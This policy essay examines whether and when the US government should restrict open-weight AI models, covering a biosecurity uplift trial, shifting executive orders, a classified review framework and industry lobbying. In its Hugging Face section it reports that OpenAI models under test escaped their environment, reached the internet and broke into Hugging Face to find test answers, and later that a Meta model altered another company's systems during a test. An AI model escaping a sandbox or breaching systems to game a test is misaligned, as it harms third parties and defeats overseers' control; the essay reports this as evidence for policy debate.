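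The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. These results are compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

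An opponent of restrictions can truthfully say that the largest trial of its kind found no significant effect on the outcome its designers had named in advance, and that participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A supporter can reply, also truthfully, that the trial was too small to rule out a serious effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A rough calculation from the internet group's success rate suggests that an 80 per cent chance would require more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

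The other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent of participants grew cells successfully, against 55.3 per cent in the internet group, a difference just short of the usual level of significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5 per cent and concluded that the benefit was probably modest.

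The result also bears on the use of expert judgment, which NTIA's template for thresholds relies on. Before the results were known, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Both figures were far too high, but their ratio, 2.25, lies inside the trial's confidence interval, so the experts may still have been right about how much AI helps.

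The trial has a more basic limitation for a decision about open weights, because it compared closed AI models with the internet, which is only one of NTIA's three comparisons. The researchers did use the models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, which makes them somewhat more like an open model whose users have removed its safeguards. But even a clear result would not have shown what open release adds. It would also have come late, because almost eight months passed between the first session and publication, longer than the policymaking runway that AISI measured for cyber skills. Hong and colleagues also caution against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do.

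### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, officials got evidence from a real attack, but it was no easier to interpret. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described how an intruder had used a malicious dataset to get into the company's internal systems, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread to several clusters of machines over a weekend. An autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, in many thousands of actions.

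Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. The analysis took hours, when it would usually take days, and no attack data or stolen credentials left the company's systems.

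At that point Hugging Face did not know whether the attacker had used a closed model or an open one. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that two of its own closed models were responsible, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had reduced their usual refusals to test their hacking skills. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software around their test environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

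The public learned which models were involved because the company running them investigated and came forward. If a criminal had run an open-weight model on private servers, its developer would have had no logs to search. Hugging Face might never have found out which model was used in the attack, and without knowing that, nobody could have used the case as evidence for or against open weights.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, cited the incident on 19 July, before its cause was known. He wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handled without issue, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. His argument relied on the fact that safeguards had hampered the defenders, which was already public. After OpenAI explained the cause, Sherman (2026) argued in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a ban on Chinese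 models would have deprived an American company of the tool that worked. Lawfare similarly described such models as filling a gap left by leading American developers.

The intrusion looks more worrying under NTIA's own method, which treats the abilities of closed models as a guide to what open ones will do later. If that guide is right, the intrusion was an early warning, and within months anyone might be able to download a model that can do the same. OpenAI said it expected such incidents to become more common as models with strong cyber skills spread. But OpenAI has a commercial interest in closed models, just as Hugging Face has one in open models, and Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has taken over the debate.

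By NTIA's standard, the incident does not count as harm from open models, because closed models did the damage. It is a good example of open models' benefits, though those benefits may be smaller than they first appear. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models for security work. If companies could join such programmes before an attack, closed models might do the same analysis, although the companies would have to send the attack data to an outside firm. Hugging Face recommended that defenders keep a capable model ready on their own machines, but added that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

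### How much proof to demand

If clear proof rarely arrives, a government has to decide how much uncertainty it will accept. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma", but recognizing the dilemma doesn't settle how much evidence a government should require, and people disagree sharply about that.

Many politicians, investors and researchers want a high standard of evidence before governments regulate AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples of this view to argue against it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill and said that policy must rest on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed departing from existing rules until people understood the marginal risks. Seventeen academics, including Bommasani, argued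 more narrowly that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard if the policy is "highly committal".

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is a biased sample of the risks. Companies choose what to disclose about their failures, researchers study what is easy to measure, and a disaster without precedent leaves no data until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth. Industries can also exploit demands for more research, as tobacco companies did for years after scientists linked smoking to disease.

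The comparison with tobacco is a reason to check who is asking for more evidence, and Casper and colleagues note that five of the seventeen academics had ties to AI companies that their article did not disclose. But the comparison does not show that those academics are wrong. The evidence against cigarettes was strong by 1965, whereas the best trial of AI and biology so far is compatible with no effect. The comparison also makes the two camps seem more separate than they are, since Casper and Bommasani later worked together on *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

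Casper and colleagues also distinguish rules about what developers may do with their systems from rules about how they do it, such as duties to register models, assess risks and report incidents. They write that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone the first kind but is a reason to adopt the second. A ban on publishing weights is a rule of the first kind, so even these critics of high standards of evidence accept that limited understanding may justify delaying one. Most of what they recommend would strengthen the monitoring half of a monitor-and-respond policy. They hope that better information will later persuade officials to act, but that leaves open how much information would be enough.

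The main objection to a low bar is that officials would restrict many harmless models. Suppose 10 of the next 100 open-weight models are dangerous. With a low bar, officials restrict 9 of these but also 18 of the 90 harmless ones, so two-thirds of the restrictions are mistakes. With a high bar, they restrict 5 dangerous models and 2 harmless ones. The low bar stops 4 more dangerous releases but leads to 16 more mistaken restrictions, so it is better only if a dangerous release does more than four times as much damage as a mistaken restriction. If only 1 model in 100 is dangerous and the tests are equally accurate, a dangerous release has to do about 44 times as much damage.

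These figures are invented, but they show what the two sides disagree about. Someone who fears a pandemic would accept the low bar even at 44 to 1, particularly since officials can lift a mistaken restriction. Someone who expects open models to cause mostly fraud and thinks dangerous ones are rare would reject the low bar. More accurate tests would narrow the disagreement, because both sides want officials to stop dangerous models and leave harmless ones alone.

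Tests may not improve in the way this requires. Krueger told a committee of Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe", as Zhang reports. The same month, Anthropic said that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. When tests can neither establish a danger nor exclude it, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under NTIA's standard the government has to show that a model is dangerous, so developers can publish a model whose safety is in doubt. If developers had to show that their models were safe, few could publish a highly capable one. Testing cannot settle which of these rules a country should adopt, and a new government may disagree with the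 last one's choice.

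## Changing governments and changing priorities

The president who has to keep a promise to restrict open-weight models may not be the one who made it. In the earlier calculation, a president restricted models in year 2 because breaking the promise would have damaged his reputation. A successor from the other party loses nothing by breaking it, so he does not restrict them. If he won votes by attacking his predecessor's policy, keeping the promise might even hurt him.

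A new government may have different goals and worry more about lost research or less about the damage a model could do. It may neglect the office that monitors the risk, and so estimate the probability of harm less accurately. Or it may withdraw a legal tool, which makes acting harder because the tool has to be rebuilt first. All of this happened in the United States after January 2025, to different degrees, and much of it had little to do with open weights.

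### The order that asked for the advice

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, commissioned NTIA's report and also required companies to report to the government if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Companies had to disclose details of the training, who held the model's weights, how they protected the weights, and how the model performed in safety tests. The requirement did not stop anyone from publishing weights, but it gave officials some of the evidence needed for a monitor-and-respond policy.

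Donald Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as he had promised during his campaign. Three days later he told agencies to review all the actions they had taken under it, and to suspend or rescind any that hindered American dominance in AI. He did not need to revoke NTIA's advice because no president had adopted it.

The repeal ended the reporting duty but left the Defense Production Act in place, so a later president could ask for the reports again by signing a new order. The government did lose its preparations for making the reports regular, since the Commerce Department had proposed a rule to do so in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump took office.

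### An export rule for closed weights

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, an export rule that mostly concerned AI chips. It also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, again with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The rule excluded published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, so a stronger open release would have loosened the controls on closed models.

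Commerce explained that the benefits of letting developers publish weights currently outweighed the risks. NTIA had taken a similar view six months earlier, but Commerce was writing a binding rule and could use export-control law. The government that had asked for NTIA's advice chose not to restrict open weights even while it was restricting closed ones, and a change of president cannot explain that choice. Given the evidence available in January 2025, it may also have been the right decision.

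In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements would have applied, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Commerce said the rule burdened companies and offended the countries it had placed in a lower tier. The decision was also an indirect loss for open-weight policy, because a working licence system would have given the government definitions that a later rule could have extended to models that developers were about to publish, and staff who knew how to classify those models.

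Congress's export-control statute remained in force after the rescission, as the Defense Production Act had after the repeal. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints.

### Promotion and monitoring together

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, changed the goal more openly. It presented open models as good for start-ups, researchers and American influence abroad, and it let developers decide whether to publish their models. It also gave NTIA the new task of bringing people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. A year earlier, NTIA had advised the president to prepare for restricting some of them. The two tasks are compatible, since NTIA had always seen benefits in openness,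 but an agency told to spread a technology has less reason to look for grounds to restrict it.

The plan kept monitoring in place. It directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, to evaluate the most advanced models for national-security risks and to examine models from rival countries. It also called for federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. In NTIA's grid, that counts as a restriction on materials, which was often an alternative to restricting weights. An administration that promotes open models can therefore still act on the risk of biological weapons without restricting the models' weights.

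According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the government hired a director for CAISI in April 2026 and fired them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the news agency that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

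Critics fear that the White House will soften the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The centre had also kept testing models, including Kimi K3, which it examined with AISI. But if its results stay inside the government, Congress can't use them to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, and developers can't use them to learn what to expect. Departing staff also take some of the government's expertise with them.

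### The framework that nobody may read

The same administration moved towards oversight of closed models in 2026. In April, Anthropic warned that its closed model Mythos was good at finding software vulnerabilities, and strictly limited its release. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order classifies both the tests of cyber skills and the threshold for coverage (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026).

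White House staff presented the finished framework to companies on 4 August. That day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing several people briefed on the meetings, that the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, and excludes open models. Under one clause, nothing in the framework may be read as restricting open models after their release. Three people familiar with the policy confirmed the exclusion to Politico (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The exclusion also applies to Chinese open models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

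The White House was still withholding the text of its framework from the public on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore don't know whether or how the framework defines "state-of-the-art", or which "trusted partners" will get early access to models. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview, although Nvidia, which publishes open models, had staff at the meetings. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the tests but saw none for hiding how the programme works. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation has requested the text under freedom-of-information law.

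The exclusion can reasonably be defended, since NTIA recommended testing closed models as a guide to later open ones. On that view, the August framework carries out the first step of a monitor-and-respond policy, even for open weights, without burdening the small companies that publish many of them.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives an example that this defence does not cover. Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model from Meta, reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's internal systems. Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the exclusion, the government could review the closed model but not its open successor. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to an industry campaign. He opposes a general ban on open models but wants the same safety reviews for open and closed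 models, and a ban on any model that fails.

### A second promise to act later

Officials may not intend to exclude open models permanently. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) cites people familiar with the 4 August meeting as saying that the administration is considering extending the framework to open models. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) describes them as excluded "at least for now". *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, relays a Wall Street Journal report that open models may face review later if their capabilities make a breakthrough. The possibility of an extension is therefore fairly well supported, but the breakthrough condition rests on a single report citing unnamed people.

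If that report is right, the government has made another promise to monitor and respond, two years after NTIA proposed one. The table compares what is publicly known about each.

| | NTIA's advice, July 2024 | Closed models, August 2026 | Open models, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Left for others to set | Exists, but classified | A "breakthrough", with no known definition |
| Who decides | No office named | NSA director, on coverage | No office known |
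| What follows | Officials "should consider intervening" | Voluntary review of up to 30 days | Perhaps the same review |
| Power to stop a release | Existing law or a new statute | None in a voluntary scheme | None in a voluntary scheme |

For closed models, the government has made progress since 2024. It now has a threshold and someone to apply it, and it finished the framework about four months after Anthropic's warning. Four months is the low end of AISI's estimate of how long policymakers have to act on AI cyber skills. The next review would be faster, because the test takes 30 days, about a quarter of that time.

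For open models, the promise is as vague as NTIA's. It is also weaker, since NTIA had restrictions in mind and this would lead only to a test that developers can decline. MacCarthy calls the framework voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses may face export controls or another intervention. That threat might persuade Meta, which has much to lose in the United States, but *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) cites a person familiar with the discussions who said China does not care about being on good terms with the US government. Officials have considered separate measures against Chinese models, such as putting their developers on the Entity List.

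Officials also need to learn about a breakthrough before the developer publishes the weights. Closed models could give them early warning. When one first showed a dangerous skill in the classified tests, the government could start reviewing any open model likely to have the same skill within months. Nothing in the public accounts of the framework suggests that officials have thought of using the tests this way, though the framework's text might show that they have.

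Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended the lack of fixed rules by saying that the framework needs a flexible structure and that a regulatory regime would be obsolete 48 hours after completing the necessary process. He has a point about speed, since officials can probably amend a voluntary framework in days, while a statute takes much longer. But officials can drop open models from an unpublished framework as quickly as they can add them, and few people outside the government would know about either change.

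### Priorities can also move towards restriction

The history of closed models is the best objection to the idea that changing priorities work against restriction. Trump set out on his first day to free AI from government constraints. Fifteen months later, his White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). In June it asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*, and it blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced systems.

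The same president who had repealed Biden's order changed course because a company showed what its model could do, not because of an election. This is how a monitor-and-respond policy should work. The change counts against any version of the strong claim in which the first restriction gets harder each year. The government had no scheme for reviewing models in January 2026 but had built one by August, and it didn't have to believe in its predecessor's promise to do so.

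The change is weaker evidence about open weights. OpenAI could limit who used its model because it controlled access, but a government request to limit access achieves nothing once the weights are public. The government could similarly ask an American developer to delay releasing weights. It chose to leave open models out of the framework while officials were saying they wanted to support them. Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* reported that a senior official had hinted in July at further executive action on open models, though the concern was mainly about China.

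Even if new governments are as likely to add restrictions as to lift them, the changes do not cancel out, because a government can lift a restriction but can't recall published weights. Suppose each new government has a 70 per cent chance of keeping a restriction it inherits. After three changes of government, the chance that the restriction is still in force is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. If any one of these governments allows the weights to be published, they will stay public whatever later governments decide.

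The end of a restriction matters less if the danger has faded by then. A three-year restriction may give software companies time to repair the flaws a model could have found, so that releasing the model afterwards does little harm. A temporary restriction helps less against biological weapons, because defences may take much longer to build.

### After the midterm elections

The administration changed direction again in the autumn. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, which he described as self-policing. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, contrasts this light approach with the June order. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the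 start of February 2027.

Members of the force met the companies on 3 December and agreed that the companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and set minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January. Several of the companies, including Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, have published open models, but none of the milestones in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) concerns publishing weights.

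Congress may want more oversight of AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both chambers in November, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require more reporting of safety incidents, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new ones. None of the reported changes would restrict open weights, but the incident reports could give officials evidence they now lack.

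A statute would be harder for the next president to discard than an executive order. Passing one over Trump's veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. The Democrats won 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, so they would need the votes of 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

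## Companies, developers and hobbyists who rely on open models

Anyone in Congress or the White House who proposes restricting open-weight models will face opposition from people and companies that already use them. By the autumn of 2026, users included Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on a Chinese model, and the maker of Cursor, a popular coding tool. The longer a government waits, the more users there are likely to be.

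In the earlier calculation, the cost of acting rose from 14 to 30 in three years. Growing use can raise this cost because the people who would lose from a restriction organise against it, and because they would have to rebuild products, research projects and public services around other models. The strength of political opposition does not always reflect how much rebuilding would be needed. A company can complain loudly about losing a model it could replace in an afternoon, and a hospital laboratory may depend heavily on a model without ever writing to an official.

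### Why the losers organise first

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often beat large ones in politics. Campaigning for a policy takes time and money, but everyone in the group benefits, including those who did nothing. In a large group, each person's share of the benefit is tiny and one more contribution makes no visible difference, so most people leave the work to others. In a small group, a single member may gain enough from the policy to justify funding the whole campaign alone.

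Suppose a restriction costs 200 companies $500,000 each, or $100 million in all, and spares 300 million people an expected loss of $1 each, or $300 million, for a net gain of $200 million. Each company has good reason to help pay for a lobbyist, but hardly anyone will write to Congress over a dollar. If the restriction spared each person only 20 cents, or $60 million in all, it would do more harm than good, but the lobbying would look the same. The number of companies opposing a restriction is therefore poor evidence of whether it is a good idea.

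Open-weight models fit Olson's account only partly. Companies that sell closed models are few and rich, and they would gain from a restriction on their competitors. Voting also takes the same effort however small the voter's stake, and some politicians have argued against Chinese models. The people whom a dangerous open model might one day harm are harder to organise because they don't know that they would be the victims.

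### Two letters in three days

In July 2026, after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported that a push within the administration to ban Chinese open models was gaining momentum again. Two days later, on 22 July, the newly formed Little Tech Association wrote to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The Indian Express reports that over 200 companies were behind the letter, while HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* reports almost 200. The companies included Proton, which sells encrypted email, and Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups.

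The association asked the administration not to cut American developers off from open-weight models available abroad, including Chinese ones. According to Exame's *'Imposto sobre IA'* (2026), it argued that this restriction would entrench the largest companies and act as a tax on intelligence. It also argued that rural hospitals, factories and defence suppliers keep control of their data when they host models themselves.

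The association's first principle was that American developers should be free to publish weights unless the government shows both that publication itself creates a material risk and that narrower safeguards would not be enough. It also accepted that federal agencies could set stricter requirements for models controlled from adversary countries when they are used in government systems or critical infrastructure. It did not want those requirements to apply merely because an American company hosted or fine-tuned published weights.

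The start-ups' position is close to NTIA's. They accepted that a restriction could be justified, but wanted the government to prove its case and rule out every milder measure first. The evidence is usually ambiguous, so a government would rarely meet that standard before the weights were published, and the association itself pointed out that controls are hard to impose afterwards.

Twenty-five companies and organisations published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026) on 24 July. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft shepherded it. The letter asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". It defended distillation (training one model on another's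 outputs) as a common technique, but called unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models a legitimate concern.

The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers cannot control weights after release and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They wanted "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". Restrictions that wait until an open model has caused harm will usually come after people have copies of it.

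The table groups the 25 original signatories by their main business. Some belong in more than one row. Nvidia and IBM, for example, also publish models.

| Main business | Original signatories | Likely interest in open models |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Nvidia, Dell Technologies | More models in use means more hardware sold |
| Business software, cloud, communications and security | Microsoft, IBM, Box, ServiceNow, Palantir, CrowdStrike, Telnyx | Cheaper models to put in their products |
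| Developing models, some or all of them open | Meta, Mistral, Reflection, Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs | Freedom to publish |
| Products built on AI models | Perplexity, Replit | Lower costs and a choice of suppliers |
| Hosting or ranking models | Hugging Face, Arena | More models to host and compare |
| Investment | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator | Lower costs for the start-ups they own shares in |
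| Non-profits and advocacy | The Linux Foundation, Mozilla, American Innovators Network | Openness as a cause, or start-ups as members |
| Mining | Mariana Minerals | Cheaper AI tools |

James (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Meta may be an exception, because it had offered its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 to paying developers since 9 July. But most signatories buy models, host them, or sell something people need to run them. CNA reported that executives at Microsoft and Palantir had already argued publicly that open models would help their customers control costs.

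The list is also a little less broad than it looks, because the American Innovators Network names Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator as partners, and both also signed separately. Y Combinator also backed the start-ups' letter two days earlier. Olson would have expected this, since an investor with shares in hundreds of start-ups has a much larger stake than any one of them and can afford to organise the rest.

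Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, and by 3 August Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, DoorDash and Uber. Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July Nvidia and more than 25 other companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to press for regulatory support for open models. The next official who proposes a restriction will therefore face opponents who already have an association, an alliance and a long list of supporters, none of which existed when NTIA gave its advice.

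### Lobbying for a ban

The start-ups accused their larger rivals of wanting a ban. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* quoted Suhail Doshi, who founded the start-up Particle and belongs to the association, as saying a ban would be great for Anthropic. David Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

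The most specific allegation comes from a single anonymous source close to the administration, who told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies approach the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. The source also warned that the measures under discussion would have a chilling effect on American companies, and so was hardly neutral. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, repeated the claim but credited it to Axios, so his article does not independently confirm it. The Next Web wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had pushed hardest for curbs on Chinese models, but gave no basis for the claim.

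Anthropic and OpenAI both deny wanting a ban. In a post Anthropic published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Fortune (2026) on 23 July that he did not support a ban on Chinese models. He had also told reporters that he had not taken part in any conversation with the administration about one, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

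These denials don't rule out lobbying. Brockman was describing his own conversations, and neither man could speak for the unnamed "allies". A company can also oppose a ban while asking for other curbs; Amodei, for example, wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Some closed-model developers may plausibly have lobbied for restrictions, since they would benefit, but the public evidence that they did so every few months is one person's claim.

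Commercial interest does not predict everyone's position either. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that how a company makes money helps predict what it thinks of open models. That works well for Nvidia but badly for Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models and signed anyway. Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Google and OpenAI may have had little to lose by signing if they thought a ban was unlikely. OpenAI has also published open models itself, so staying away would have been awkward.

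Amodei objects that a ban on American use would not fix anything "because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", though he admits it would protect American AI companies from competition, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. If he is right, nearly all the harm from a ban would fall on people who were never a danger. MacCarthy disagrees, arguing that criminals also get weights from Hugging Face or run models on the servers of large cloud companies, all of which a US ban can reach. He says a ban would leave dangerous models to be traded illegally, like stolen credit cards and drugs. Determined attackers could still get them, but careless or merely curious people might not bother.

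### Hobbyists and independent developers

Many people run open models for non-commercial reasons, such as experimenting at home, writing free software, or adapting models to languages and subjects that companies neglect. They are represented in the July letters only through organisations that serve them. Later signatories of Nvidia's letter included Ollama and LM Studio, which make programs for running models on a personal computer, and EleutherAI, a research group that began as an online community of volunteers.

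Hobbyists are hard to count. People and automated systems download gpt-oss-120b 3 million or more times a month, but the number of downloads differs from the number of people using it. A company's systems may download the same file every time they start a new server, while a hobbyist may download a model once and share it with friends. Counting the models on Hugging Face is also unreliable, since one enthusiast can upload dozens of variants and most people who use a model never upload anything.

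The fight over California's SB 1047 in 2024 gives some idea of how independent developers can influence legislation. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to take safety precautions, including being able to shut a model down. Academics and open-source developers objected that nobody who publishes weights can shut down a copy on someone else's computer. The bill's sponsor narrowed the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control, and the legislature passed the bill. Governor Newsom then vetoed it, partly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

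Meta, Google, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill and had far more influence in Sacramento than hobbyists did, so it would be wrong to credit hobbyists with the veto. The amendment dealt directly with a problem specific to open weights, so it is better evidence that technical objections can change a bill, though companies raised that problem too.

By Olson's reasoning, hobbyists should be politically weak, since they are numerous and each has little money at stake. They also have less to lose than they may fear, because a restriction on the most capable models would hardly affect someone with a single graphics card, who cannot run Kimi K3 at home. A rule that covered small models would affect them more, but it would be very hard to enforce against people who already have copies.

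### How much would companies have to rebuild?

Doshi predicted that after a ban there would be "hundreds of companies that instantly die". He also said, "We're all going to have to spend money on Anthropic". Most companies would probably survive but face this new expense.

As an invented example, suppose a start-up pays $20,000 a month to use an open model, would pay $60,000 a month for a closed model that does the same work, and would spend $100,000 on rewriting and testing its software to switch. A ban on the open model would cost it $580,000 in the first year, of which $480,000 is the difference in price. If the government had imposed the ban before the start-up chose a model, the company would have avoided the $100,000 but not the $480,000, so most of the loss comes from the restriction itself rather than the delay.

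Delaying a restriction makes the loss it causes more visible. A founder who has built a company around a cheap open model can say how much a ban would cost her and sign a letter opposing it, while one who never had the model does not know what she is missing. The total loss also grows as more companies adopt open models. A ban might also raise the price of closed models by removing competition, which would hurt companies that never used open ones.

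The most recent figures on use come from a Reuters report carried by the Hindustan Times in November 2026. The three most popular models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers models from many developers, were Chinese. The ranking counts tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, so it measures volume, not importance. A company might use a cheap model to sort millions of messages and an expensive one for a few decisions on which its business depends. The ranking also leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and anyone who runs a model on private machines. People who use OpenRouter have chosen a service that makes it easy to change models, so they are probably less tied to any one model than other users are.

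In a survey of start-up founders connected with Y Combinator, nearly half of the responding companies said they ran most of their live operations on open-weight models, mostly through American hosts or on their own hardware. The association reported this result itself, and nobody has independently verified it. Founders who rely on open models may also have been more likely to respond.

Individual cases show how much dependence varies:

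- Anysphere built Composer 2, the model inside Cursor, on a version of Moonshot's Kimi. This is deep dependence, because extra training changes one particular set of weights. To move to another model, Anysphere would have to repeat the training and check the results.
- Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer-service agent. The company says its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that it reaches its few Chinese models only through approved American providers.
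- DoorDash sends some tasks in an internal system through Kimi. According to Fortune (2026), it plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and give routine analysis to Chinese open models because they are dramatically cheaper.
- The website of the Federal Register, where the US government publishes proposed regulations, offered a search tool that used Qwen. The Straits Times' *US government website used AI search tool from China* reported that the tool disappeared on 16 September, around the time people began posting about it on social media.

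The government website had other ways to search, so losing this one caused no obvious trouble. DoorDash gives the cheap model the tasks it could most easily move to another model. Only Cursor is a clear case of a product that someone would have to rebuild. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during the July intrusion was a different kind of dependence, on having a capable model available in an emergency, which token counts would not reveal.

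Journalists or members of Congress had reason to notice all of these cases, and all of them involve Chinese models. They are weak evidence about universities, hospitals or public agencies that quietly run older American or French models. A small research group may find it harder to switch models than Airbnb does, since it has fewer engineers and may need to keep the same model so that others can repeat its experiments.

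### Models people have and models they are waiting for

How much users would lose also depends on what the government restricts. A ban on publishing new weights leaves existing files in place, so a company can keep running its current models for as long as it has working computers. The table compares four kinds of rule.

| Rule | Company that rents an open model from a US host | Company that runs its own copy |
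|---|---|---|
| Developers may not publish certain new weights | Keeps its current model but may get no successor | Keeps its current model but may get no successor |
| US hosts must remove a model | Must switch, or obtain the weights and hardware | Keeps its model |
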